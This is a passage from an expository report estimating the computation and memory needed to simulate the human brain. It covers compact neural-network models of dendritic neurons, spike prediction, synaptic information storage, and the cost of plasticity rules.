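Spieler and colleagues used the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released, and required the same score, an AUC of 0.991.

| Network | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network (2021) | about 10 million |
| LSTM | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,000 |

The largest reduction in parameter count, almost fortyfold, came from the LSTM (long short-term memory), a general-purpose recurrent network from 1997 that has nothing to do with dendrites. The ELM neuron reduced the count by another factor of five, and the Branch-ELM version by a further factor of six or seven.

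About 51,000 of the ELM neuron's 53,000 parameters connect its 1,278 traces to its 40 hidden units. The Branch-ELM neuron first sums the traces of neighbouring synapses into 45 branch totals and passes only those totals to the hidden layer, which takes 1,800 connections. More than half of its 8,000 parameters are synaptic weights, because it samples each input in three or four places and learns a separate weight for each place. The smallest version that Spieler and colleagues report had 15 memory values and 5,329 parameters, and still scored 0.9915.

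This last reduction depends on knowing how the synapses are arranged on the cell. Adjacent rows in the data mostly come from neighboring synapses on the same dendrite, and each branch total covers a window of adjacent rows. When Spieler and colleagues ignored this ordering, the predictions got worse. Anyone simulating a neuron from a map of its synapses would have this information, so it's fair to use it when estimating how much computing a simulation needs. The plain ELM neuron doesn't use it, so its results show what a network can achieve from the spikes alone.

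The network needed between 10 and 20 memory values to predict the cell well. Giving them all the same time constant of about 25 milliseconds, which is typical of a neuron's membrane, worked well enough. Removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse, so the cell does more than add up its inputs. However, the network could simply add up the inputs within each branch before passing them to the hidden layer, as in the two-layer model of Poirazi and her colleagues.

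A point neuron did far worse on the same data. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 1,280 parameters reached an AUC of 0.912, which means it ranked about 9 pairs in 100 wrongly, ten times as many as the smallest Branch-ELM neuron. Its typical voltage error was 2.29 millivolts, compared with 0.66 for the Branch-ELM neuron. A version whose threshold rises after each spike did no better. Spieler and colleagues suggest this may be because the fitted models never reached their threshold. An ELM neuron with one memory value and no hidden layer reached an AUC of 0.926.

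The simulated cell is more complex than a point neuron, but copying it takes thousands of parameters rather than the millions that the 2021 result suggested. Both figures apply to a single simulated rat cell under random input.

### How well simple models predict recorded neurons

Researchers can test smaller models against recordings from real neurons, which don't depend on any simulation. They usually inject a fluctuating current into the cell body of a neuron in a slice, record its spikes, fit a model to part of the recording and use it to predict the rest. They often divide the model's score by a measure of how closely the neuron's own responses agree when the same current is repeated.

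In the late 2000s, neuroscientists ran open competitions to predict the spikes of single neurons. Carlsmith's report cites results that Wulfram Gerstner and Richard Naud published in 2009, in which an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6 per cent of a pyramidal cell's spikes and 81.6 per cent of an inhibitory neuron's. Their 2012 review reports that several simple models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes for pyramidal cells and 60 to 100 per cent for fast-spiking inhibitory neurons.

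In 2018 Corinne Teeter and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Brain Science fitted integrate-and-fire models of increasing complexity to 645 mouse neurons. The more complex models better predicted the cells' responses to currents that had not been used in the fitting, though all of them still represented each neuron as a single point.

These results leave out the dendrites, which the complexity objection is about, because current injected into the cell body does not pass through them. In 2014 Naud and colleagues injected noisy current into both the cell body and the apical dendrite of layer 5 pyramidal cells. A two-compartment model matched 50 per cent of the spikes, or 72 per cent after allowing for the cells' own variability, which implies that the cells matched their own earlier responses only about 69 per cent of the time. The best comparable score with current into the cell body alone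 was 76 per cent, so input to the dendrite did not make the cells much harder to predict. However, injecting current at two points only crudely imitates input from thousands of synapses.

Simulated cells are easier to predict than real ones. In 2005 Romain Brette and Gerstner showed that an integrate-and-fire model with a few extra terms could predict 96 per cent of the spikes in a detailed simulation to within 2 milliseconds. The figure for real pyramidal cells is 60 to 82 per cent. The difference may come from noise in the real cells, or from mechanisms that the simulations lack.

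The best evidence with natural input comes from the retina, where experimenters can control the light and record the output spikes. One simple model of a retinal output cell takes a weighted sum of the light over a patch of the image and over time, then passes the total through a curve. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist who studies the retina, reported in 2016 that such a model's predictions for a natural film had a correlation of 80 per cent with the real response, while repeated responses of the same cell correlated at 85 to 90 per cent. In 2019 Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a three-layer convolutional network on salamander retina and got a correlation above 0.7, where the cells' own reliability was 0.8. The animals and images differed, so we can't tell from the scores which model is better, but they show that a simple model can come close to a cell's own reliability. However,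 Carlsmith estimates that the deep networks for single cells use between 10^7 and 10^10 FLOP/s each.

A model can score highly and still fail seriously. Stephen Baccus, another retina researcher, told Carlsmith that correlation measures don't account for what a signal means, and gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. Carlsmith compares neuron models to a program that predicts the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without producing a meaningful sentence. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the timing of individual spikes matters or only their rate. Carlsmith guesses that the rate is enough in many contexts but not all.

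These doubts are smaller when researchers know what a neuron is for. One neuron in the locust helps it jump away from approaching objects. The neuron's dendrites and cell body seem to perform a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication, which a program could do directly without simulating the cell's biophysics. In the crab's stomach, about 30 neurons produce rhythms that control the stomach's muscles, and models without dendrites reproduce those rhythms well. Eve Marder, who has studied this circuit for decades, cautions that its complicated mechanisms also let it move smoothly between different rhythms, which most models can't do.

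### From one neuron to the whole brain

The table below estimates the computation needed to simulate the whole brain, assuming every neuron needs the same amount. It multiplies each model's operations per millisecond by 1,000 and then by the number of neurons, so the totals are calculated rather than measured. The per-neuron figures for the integrate-and-fire and Hodgkin-Huxley models come from a 2004 comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which Carlsmith cites. The Hodgkin-Huxley model calculates the flow of ions that produces a spike, but treats the neuron as a single point. The figure for the 2021 network is Carlsmith's own estimate, and the network's lead author told him it looked about right. The ELM figures assume one multiplication and one addition for each parameter.

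| Model of each neuron | FLOPs per millisecond | All 86 billion neurons (FLOP/s) | 16 billion cortical neurons (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 to 13 | 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 | 8 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200 | 10^17 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 16,000 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^17 |
| ELM neuron | 106,000 | 9 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 2021 network | 20 million | 1.7 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^20 |

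Two operations per parameter is a reasonable estimate because an ELM neuron uses each weight once per millisecond. Spieler and colleagues also plotted accuracy against FLOPs per sample, and the ELM neuron was more accurate than the earlier networks for any given amount of computation, as well as for any given size. They add that an implementation designed for speed could use fewer FLOPs.

The Branch-ELM estimate can be reduced without changing the neuron's output. All the traces fade at the same rate, so a program can keep one running total for each branch instead of one for each synapse, and add to it only when a spike arrives. The hidden layer then accounts for nearly all of the computation, about 7,000 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. The totals fall to about 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain and 10^17 FLOP/s for the cortex.

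The cortical column is the better guide to how much computing power complicated dendrites require, because most neurons outside the cortex are cerebellar granule cells, which have too few inputs to need a model built for a pyramidal cell. Treating all 70 billion non-cortical neurons as integrate-and-fire cells adds less than 10^15 FLOP/s. The cortical estimate is still too high for some cortical neurons, which are smaller than the layer 5 cell, and may be too low for human ones, which Aizenbud and colleagues found harder to copy than rat cells.

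By this count, the evidence from models of single neurons now supports about 10^17 FLOP/s for the cortex, roughly the top of Carlsmith's range. That is at least a hundred times the basic sum but thousands of times less than the 2021 network implied. An estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s would now need other evidence.

Most of the remaining gap comes from recalculating every neuron a thousand times a second. At the highest input rates in the training data, the simulated cell received about 16,000 spikes per second, so Branch-ELM, the program that needs less computation, uses roughly 440 FLOPs per spike. At lower input rates it would use more FLOPs per spike, because it runs the hidden layer whether or not any spikes have arrived. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to avoid recalculating at every time-step, but reproducing spike times to the millisecond, as Beniaguev and colleagues required, makes this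 harder.

Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy before he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested to Carlsmith a reason why dendrites should add little to the computation needed to model a neuron. Much of what dendrites do amounts to summing some of the neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the total. Because a dendrite is a branching tree, it can't contain more of these functions than it has inputs. If each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear function takes ten, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 FLOPs, and a neuron with ten branches of 100 inputs each needs 1,120. Even with as many functions as inputs, the total is only about eleven times that of the point neuron.

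Several experts whom Carlsmith consulted found this kind of argument plausible, but the computational neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical. Carlsmith points out that the argument assumes a program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every time-step. If each input receives one spike per second, only one spike arrives per millisecond across all the inputs, and a point neuron needs a single addition. Recalculating 100 branches in that millisecond would take about 1,000 FLOPs, so the dendrites would multiply the computation required by a thousand.

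Each hidden unit in the Branch-ELM neuron takes input from every branch, so the model is not a tree. A tree with 45 branches would need about 500 FLOPs per millisecond, roughly the same as recalculating the two-layer model every millisecond and a fourteenth of what the hidden layer uses. If a tree-shaped version could match the Branch-ELM neuron's score, the estimate for the whole cortex would fall to about 10^16 FLOP/s.

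### Spending a budget on complex neurons or on more of them

The computing power needed to copy a neuron doesn't show what the neuron's complexity is useful for. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by teaching a living layer 5 cell a task that needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that one cell could do it. A large enough artificial neuron can manage comparable tasks. An ELM neuron with 150 memory values and about 100,000 parameters scored 77 per cent on a test of judging whether a path joined two dots in an image, seeing one pixel at a time over about 16,000 steps. A standard Transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, failed to learn the task. But this ELM neuron was larger than the one that copied the cortical cell, and Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing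 conclusions about what living neurons can learn, because their training method is biologically implausible.

Brains use neurons in networks, where the complexity of neurons trades off against their number. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, asked how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between adding neurons and making each one more complex. They trained networks of ELM neurons on two tasks, reporting the sum of two spoken digits encoded as spikes and predicting the next character in Wikipedia text.

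With no limit on size, the networks improved with more neurons, more complex neurons or more connections. With a fixed number of parameters, the best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity, and networks with very simple neurons or only a few very complex ones did badly. On the Wikipedia text, the best network at one parameter count had 512 neurons with 15 memory values each, or about 3,200 parameters per neuron. When the parameter count quadrupled, the best had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory values each, or about 5,900 parameters per neuron. Spieler, Martius and Levina also found that intermediate complexity was best when they fixed the number of FLOPs or the running time instead, so the result doesn't depend on counting parameters.

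They explain it with a formula for how much useful information a layer of neurons carries:

I = ½ Σ log₂(1 + s · i^(−β)), summed from i = 1 to N, where N = P / (k + c)

P is the total number of parameters, k the number inside each neuron, c the number on its connections and N the number of neurons that P allows. Each neuron's signal-to-noise ratio, s, rises as k^α up to a ceiling. The factor i^(−β) makes each further independent part of the layer's activity count for less than the one before, because neurons' activity partly overlaps. With P fixed, increasing k raises s but reduces N.

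The measured values on the Wikipedia task were 0.072 for α and 1.17 for β. With those values, doubling the parameters inside every neuron raises I by roughly 5 per cent, and so does doubling the number of neurons from 512 to 1,024. The formula, fitted to results at one budget, gave predictions for other budgets that had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured scores.

The same fit implies that extra parameters stop helping at about 19,000 per neuron. This limit is rough, since Spieler, Martius and Levina read it off a curve by eye, but it is far below the ten million in the 2021 copy. For these tasks, then, moderately complex neurons made good use of a limited number of parameters, while a neuron as large as that copy would have wasted most of its parameters. It is unclear whether the tasks resemble what a cortex does. The networks were also small, and they predicted Wikipedia text much less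 well than the best published result the paper cites (1.65 bits per character for the standard network, against 0.97). And a brain is probably limited more by energy and space than by a number of parameters.

To support the idea that noise falls with size, they also fitted ELM neurons of many sizes to the simulated layer 5 cell. The error in predicted voltage fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold, and at no size did the model suddenly become adequate. The largest neuron, with 100 memory values, had an AUC of 0.9938. A threshold stricter than 0.991 would therefore raise the figure of 8,000 parameters.

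### Byrnes's case that dendrites are cheap

Steven Byrnes disputes the objection, arguing that some of what dendrites do takes less computing than the additions in the basic sum. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) estimates how much computing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks, would need once people had the right algorithm and had spent a few years making it efficient. He thought it 75 per cent likely that one high-end gaming computer from January 2023 would be enough.

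He treats the brain's own computation as an upper limit on what AGI would need, since programmers could always copy it. He narrows Carlsmith's range for spikes through synapses to between 10^13 and 10^14 per second, and regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit for AGI. The graphics card in his example, an Nvidia RTX 4090, can do about that much.

Complicated dendrites don't raise Byrnes's limit. In one model that he cites, a dendritic spike occurs when about ten neighbouring synapses are active together, and a single spike is enough to affect the cell. The calculation is then an AND within each cluster of synapses and an OR between clusters. A neuron with 1,000 clusters of ten synapses needs about 10,000 of these one-bit operations, but an ordinary processor can do 64 at a time, so the total is about 160 instructions. Byrnes argues that multiplying each input by a weight and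 adding up the results is a wasteful way to compute an AND, and also the wrong calculation, because it combines distant synapses that can't produce a dendritic spike together.

This works only if dendrites are close to all-or-nothing. In slices, a branch's response depends on the strength, timing and order of its inputs, and the ELM neuron needed 10 to 20 graded memory values to copy the simulated cell. An AND and an OR would miss much of that. Byrnes could answer that the brain's algorithm may not use the detail they miss. He also doubts that the best program would have one virtual neuron for each real one. The cortex contains small columns of about 100 closely connected neurons, and he suspects that programmers could do the job of a whole column with something simpler. If so, the computation needed to copy any one neuron would hardly matter. But he concedes that nobody really knows what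 these columns do, so his suggestion is a guess.

Other objections in the discussion that followed, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, concern hardware more than neurons. One commenter argued that a graphics card reaches 10^14 FLOP/s only on dense grids of numbers, whereas each cortical neuron connects to a small fraction of its neighbours. Filling in the missing connections with zeros and updating everything a hundred times a second would take about 10^17 FLOP/s. Skipping the zeros doesn't help much, because the card then spends its time fetching weights from memory. Even then, matching the brain would take about a hundred cards.

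Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models, estimated the required computation at 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second, which 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could supply in theory. He thought the problem was memory. He assumed 68 billion neurons (fewer than the usual 86 billion) with 1,000 connections each. At one byte per connection, the weights would take up 68 terabytes. The three machines he proposed, with 48 chips in total, would hold only about 5 per cent of that. He estimated that enough hardware to hold it all would cost around $50 million.

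Byrnes replied that counting synapses probably overstates the brain's useful storage by a factor of 100 to 1,000, since the brain may need many synapses to store what a program could store as one connection. Another participant answered that spare capacity might help a network learn, even if what it learned would fit in less space, and neither could show the other was wrong.

Complicated dendrites add very little to this memory problem. A Branch-ELM neuron needs 45 branch totals and 20 memory values of its own. If all neurons of one type could share a single hidden layer, each neuron would have to store little else besides its synaptic weights. For 86 billion neurons, these values total under 6 × 10^12 numbers, compared with at least 10^14 synaptic weights, which a brain of point neurons would also need.

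## Synapses, plasticity and molecular state

The estimates so far have treated each synaptic weight as a fixed number that a program adds when a spike arrives. A real synapse passes on only some of the spikes that reach it, spreads the effect of each over many milliseconds, and changes its strength with use. Any of these could increase the number of operations or the amount of memory in the estimate.

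### What happens when a spike arrives

The end of an axon holds neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles. When a spike arrives, each vesicle ready for release has some chance of emptying into the gap between the neurons. According to a textbook that Carlsmith cites, the chance that a spike triggers release at a given site can be below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. Identical spikes can therefore produce a response one time and none the next.

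A program can copy the randomness of synaptic release by drawing a random number for each spike and comparing it with the release probability. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that this sampling would take little compute. It might even save compute, since the program can skip the addition whenever nothing is released. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, considered it an open question whether the brain controls the randomness in some more complicated way, though he said models of neural networks almost never include it.

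The amount released also depends on recent spikes. In a model that Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram published in 1997, a terminal has a limited stock of transmitter, each spike uses a fixed fraction of what is left, and the stock gradually refills. Suppose each spike uses half, and the stock recovers with a time constant of 800 milliseconds. If the stock is full at the first spike, a second spike 100 milliseconds later has 56 per cent of the first one's effect, because the stock has refilled only to that level. The program must store each synapse's stock and the time of its last spike, and needs perhaps fifteen to twenty operations per spike to update them.

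The basic sum also adds the whole effect of a spike at once. In a real synapse the transmitter opens channels, so the membrane's conductance (how easily ions pass through it) rises, then falls as the channels close. In his 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar treated this as a filter that turns each spike into a smooth pulse, and allowed 40 FLOPs per spike for it. He may have reached 40 by counting two operations for each of the pulse's 20 milliseconds. He added one FLOP for multiplying by the weight and at least ten for learning. With 240 trillion synapses each receiving five spikes a second, the total is about 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At the more realistic 0.1 to 1 spike per second, it is between 10^15 and 10^16.

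Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was unsure how Sarpeshkar reached 40. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he agreed that a model with no time course would give the wrong output, because spikes have to coincide and add up properly. But he expected that programmers could simplify the calculation or leave it out.

Synapses whose pulses have the same shape can share one pair of running totals for the whole point neuron, one for the rise and one for the fall. This simplification is exact, and it also makes the Branch-ELM neuron smaller. Decaying the two totals every millisecond takes 2,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or under 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain. If each neuron has fifty branches that need separate totals, the brain figure rises to about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

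The 100 FLOPs per spike behind Carlsmith's upper estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave room for complications he may have missed.

Programs that update every synapse every millisecond would need far more, between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s at ten operations per update. None of the processes described so far requires this, because each quantity follows a known curve between spikes, and the program can calculate its value when the next spike arrives. NMDA receptors are harder to simulate because their current depends on a local voltage that other inputs keep changing. Even so, a program can do the millisecond updates once per branch instead of once per synapse.

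### How finely a synapse is set

How much memory a synapse needs depends on how many different strengths it can have. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated this from anatomy in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus measuring 6 by 6 by 5 micrometres and containing 449 synapses. Most were on spines, and the volume of a spine's head is a good proxy for the strength of its synapse because bigger heads are associated with more receptors and vesicles.

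Sometimes one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of dendrite, so they have had nearly the same history. If history sets a synapse's strength precisely, their spine heads, whose size reflects that strength, should be the same size, and any difference between them measures how imprecise the process is.

The block contained 10 usable pairs, and tissue from two other rats contained 7 more. The sizes within a pair were very close, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083, compared with 0.39 when one axon met two different dendrites. Small synapses matched as closely as large ones.

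Bartol and colleagues then estimated how many distinguishable sizes would fit between the smallest head and the largest, which was 60 times as big. They counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. With a variation of 0.083, each size has to be about 17 per cent larger than the one before. Multiplying by 1.17 about 26 times gives 60, so there are 26 sizes. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

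No single spike can convey a strength that precisely, because release is random. If a synapse releases transmitter with probability p, averaging the randomness down to a variation of CV takes

n = (1 − p) / (p × CV²)

spikes. For p = 0.1 and CV = 0.083 that is about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. For p = 0.5 it is 145 spikes, or about two and a half minutes. Bartol and colleagues conclude that the cell must average over minutes of activity when it sets a synapse's size. They see the noise as a possible way to save energy, since the stored strength has to be stable but the response to each spike does not.

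Seventeen pairs is a small sample, and the counting method proved fragile. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) went back to the same block and used only its ten pairs, with a reported median variation of 0.12. They sorted all 288 complete spine heads by size, grouped the smallest with every head that differed from it by no more than the two heads of a typical pair do, then started the next group with the next head. Each group spans about 19 per cent in size. The full range was now 163-fold, enough for about 30 groups, but it had gaps, so the heads filled only 24.

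If all 24 sizes were equally common, knowing a synapse's size would give 4.59 bits of information. Some were much more common than others (one group held 36 spine heads), which lowers the average to 4.1 bits. The margins of error are wide (±5.4 sizes and ±0.39 bits), so the 2015 figure of 4.7 bits is not clearly wrong. The two methods differ more in their sensitivity to outliers. When Samavat and colleagues added one unusually large spine head from an older study, the 2015 method gave 39 sizes and the new one gave 25.

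The 4.7-bit figure also varies within the hippocampus and with learning. Samavat et al. (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, measured another layer after long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that experimenters cause by stimulating a pathway intensely. Within 30 minutes the spine heads there had spread to 10 distinct sizes, or 3 bits, and they stayed that way for at least two hours. So 4.7 bits is a poor value to use for the whole brain.

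### Memory for a whole brain

At 4.1 to 4.7 bits each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold between 50 and 590 terabytes. Using a full byte for each synapse's strength is simpler and takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes. Carlsmith also collects estimates as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse, or about 3 terabytes for 10^14 synapses. The low estimates come partly from theories of how much a network can reliably recall from its synapses, which can be much less than the synapses could physically record.

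Measuring the information in each synapse separately can also underestimate how much a network remembers. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections* analyses Hopfield networks, simple models of memory that store patterns in the connections between units, and finds that a group of synapses can hold more information about the stored patterns than its members do separately. This doesn't raise the network's capacity above the number of synapses times the bits each can store.

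Recording which neurons each synapse connects may take more memory than recording its strength. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, about eight times as many as the strength. This adds some 460 terabytes for 10^14 synapses and 4,600 for 10^15. The many connections that stay within a small region could use shorter addresses, and wiring that followed simple rules wouldn't need to be stored at all. Eugene Izhikevich relied on such rules when he simulated a model the size of a human brain. He estimated that storing all the synapses would take 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time-step. This worked because his wiring was random within set rules, and it wouldn't work for wiring that records what an animal has learned.

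### A rule for changing a synapse

Neuroscientists call lasting changes in synapses plasticity. Many think calcium in the spine determines the direction of the change, with a moderate rise weakening the synapse and a large one strengthening it. Some of the calcium enters through NMDA receptors, and more enters through channels opened by a back-propagating spike.

Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel turned this into a model in 2012. Their calcium level, c, jumps whenever the synapse receives a spike or the neuron fires, and then decays. The synapse has a strength ρ between 0 and 1, which changes according to

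τ dρ/dt = −ρ(1 − ρ)(½ − ρ) + γₚ(1 − ρ)[c > θₚ] − γ_d ρ[c > θ_d]

plus a noise term. Each square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. While calcium is above the lower threshold, θ_d, the last term pulls the strength down. Above the higher threshold, θₚ, the middle term pushes it up at the same time, and harder.

Take values that fit this scheme. A received spike adds 1 unit of calcium after a delay of 13.7 milliseconds, an output spike adds 2 units at once, and calcium decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The thresholds are 1 and 1.3, and the upward push is 1.61 times as strong as the downward one. For a synapse halfway between its extremes:

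| Timing of the spikes | Time above lower threshold | Time above upper threshold | Upward push (upper time × 1.61) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output spike alone | 13.9 ms | 8.6 ms | 13.9 | None |
| Input 20 ms before output | 20.1 ms | 14.8 ms | 23.9 | Strengthens |
| Input 10 ms after output | 23.4 ms | 12.9 ms | 20.8 | Weakens |

A synapse gets stronger if its input helped make the cell fire and weaker if its input came too late. The order of the spikes matters only because it changes how long calcium stays above each threshold, and the equation has no term for the order itself.

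The time constant τ is minutes long, so one pairing barely changes ρ, and experimenters typically repeat a pairing dozens of times. Once activity stops, only the first term remains. It pushes ρ towards 0 if ρ is below a half and towards 1 if ρ is above, so in the long run the synapse stores one bit. This is hard to reconcile with 24 or 26 synapse sizes, unless each synapse contains many such switches.

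A program that updated this equation every millisecond at every synapse would again need 10^18 FLOP/s or more. But calcium decays along a known curve, so the program can calculate how long calcium stays above each threshold and update ρ only when a spike arrives or the neuron fires. Each update takes one exponential, two logarithms and a few other steps, or about 40 FLOPs if each exponential or logarithm takes ten. All of the neuron's synapses need updating each time it fires, which roughly doubles the number of updates. The total is then about 80 FLOPs per arriving spike, or between 8 × 10^14 and 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain.

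Different synapses on the same neuron may follow different plasticity rules. In a 2025 *Science* paper, William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, repeatedly imaged the same synapses on layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons in the motor cortex of mice as the mice learned a movement. On the apical dendrites, the synapses that strengthened tended to be those active together with their neighbours. On the basal dendrites, they were the ones active when the cell fired. When the researchers blocked the neurons from firing, the basal synapses strengthened less and the apical ones were unaffected.

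The difference in plasticity rules between synapses matters a good deal for understanding how the cortex learns but much less for the operation count, since each synapse follows only one rule and a program needs only a label to identify it. The apical rule depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses, but a model with separate branches already keeps a running total for each branch.

### Branches, excitability and wiring

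Plasticity also occurs outside synapses. In 2008 Attila Losonczy, Judit Makara and Jeffrey Magee found in slices of rat hippocampus that activity can change how strongly one branch's spikes affect the cell body, through potassium channels in that branch. In the two-layer model of a neuron, this amounts to adjusting α, the weight on a whole branch. A neuron can also change its firing threshold or its resting voltage. These changes add little to either budget, because each neuron has few branches. Fifty adjustable numbers for each of 86 billion neurons come to about 4 × 10^12, about 4% of the smallest estimate for the synapses.

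The brain's wiring also changes. Carlsmith cites a study of adult mice in which, over two weeks, 3 to 5 per cent of spines disappeared and a similar share formed. If 5 per cent of human synapses turned over every two weeks, the brain would replace between 4 and 40 million of them per second. At a million FLOPs per replacement, simulating this would take only 4 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. New neurons would add even less, since adults seem to grow hundreds a day at most.

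The location of a new synapse can also carry information. In his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) studied integrate-and-fire neurons in which each incoming axon made several contacts and the dendrites delayed and smoothed each input according to its location. With a simple learning rule, such a neuron could learn to fire at precise times in response to particular patterns of input. He also used his deep-network copy of a cortical cell to work out where on the dendrites synapses should go for the cell to compute XOR. A program with this ability would have to store the position of every contact on the dendritic tree. That would take perhaps six bits per contact to identify one of fifty branches, more than it takes to store the contact's strength.

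### Several hidden variables behind one strength

A synapse that changes easily soon overwrites what it has learned, and one that changes with difficulty learns slowly. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a way round this in 2016. Their model synapse is like a row of beakers connected by tubes. The level in the first beaker, u₁, is the strength that spikes encounter, and the others are hidden. For beaker k the rule is

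Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ(uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

where C is the beaker's width and g the width of the tube after it. Learning pours liquid into the first beaker or takes some out. Liquid then flows between neighbours until their levels match. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each beaker takes about four times as long to respond. A brief change to the first beaker fades as later learning disturbs it, but part of it has already reached the slow beakers, which push the strength back towards the old value.

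In earlier models, the number of memories that a population of synapses could keep grew at best as the square root of the number of synapses. In this model, it grows almost in proportion. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 synapses could keep about 10,000 memories rather than 100. The model supports the view that real synapses need hidden variables, but it doesn't establish that they have the particular ones it proposes.

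To cover timescales from one second to a human lifetime, about 2.5 billion seconds, a synapse needs roughly sixteen beakers, because 4^16 is about 4 billion. A program can update each beaker a quarter as often as the one before, so the total work is 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …, which is less than 1⅓ times the work for the first beaker. Memory grows sixteenfold, however, and at one byte per beaker, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 1,600 to 16,000 terabytes.

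Experience with artificial networks supports the same conclusion. Carlsmith cites work by Christos Kaplanis and colleagues, who gave each synapse in a learning program 30 extra variables of this type and found that the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

### A budget for learning

There is no agreed account of how the brain learns, so Carlsmith looks at what various candidates would cost:

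| Learning method | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Hebbian rules, which depend on the activity of the two connected neurons | 3 to 5 FLOPs per update |
| Hidden variables, as in Benna and Fusi's model | 2 to 30 times a network with one number per synapse |
| Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks | Twice the cost of running the network |
| Random changes, kept when they bring reward | Less than gradient descent, but needs more data |
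| Second-order methods, which also use the curvature of the error | Grows as a polynomial in the size of the network |

Carlsmith estimates that learning takes 1 to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike, the same as transmission, which comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The calcium rule falls near the top of that range, and only second-order methods would exceed it. Christiano thought it extremely implausible that the brain uses such methods, and Marblestone hadn't seen anyone propose how it could.

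He also argues from energy use. Lennie estimates that neurons in the cortex use 54 per cent of its energy to maintain their resting voltage and to spike, and that glial cells use another 10 per cent to maintain their own resting voltage. If computation were proportional to energy use, learning could at most double the total. The argument is weak, as he partly admits, because simulating a process in detail can take many FLOPs even when the process uses almost no energy.

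Learning would take more computation under some other assumptions. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses, and there are far more channels than synapses. Marblestone estimated a total of 10 to 100 FLOPs for each spike at a synapse and thought thousands "would be very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms and all of them are noisy. He could imagine a synapse as a device with dozens of internal states, in which recent spikes, ion concentrations and nearby chemical signals all affect the response. A program could replace such a device with a table that gives the next state for each combination of present state and input, and look up one entry per spike.

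### Molecules that might hold a memory

Molecules in the synapse set its strength. The best known is CaMKII, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins. Calcium activates it, and its subunits can then attach phosphate groups to one another, which keeps it active after the calcium has gone. From the 1980s the neuroscientist John Lisman argued that this made it a molecular memory switch. Bartol and colleagues suggest that CaMKII is the part of the synapse that averages activity over minutes. In 2009 Ryohei Yasuda's group measured CaMKII in single spines and found that most of its activity died away within minutes of the synapse being strengthened, although the spines stayed enlarged, so it may start a lasting change without storing it.

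Lasting synaptic changes seem to need new proteins. Some spines contain ribosomes and can make their own, while others depend on proteins from the dendrite. Weak stimulation alone produces a change that fades, but if strong stimulation reaches neighbouring synapses within about an hour, the weakly stimulated synapse can use the proteins made for them, and its change lasts. This sharing works much less well between synapses on different branches. A program could represent this process with a tag on each synapse and a protein supply for each branch.

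Neurons switch some genes on within minutes of activity, which is fast for gene expression. A program that tracked the activity of about 20,000 genes in each of 86 billion neurons, and updated each gene's value once a minute with ten operations, would use about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, well inside the range of the basic sum. It would also have to store 1.7 × 10^15 numbers, more than the highest estimate of the number of synapses.

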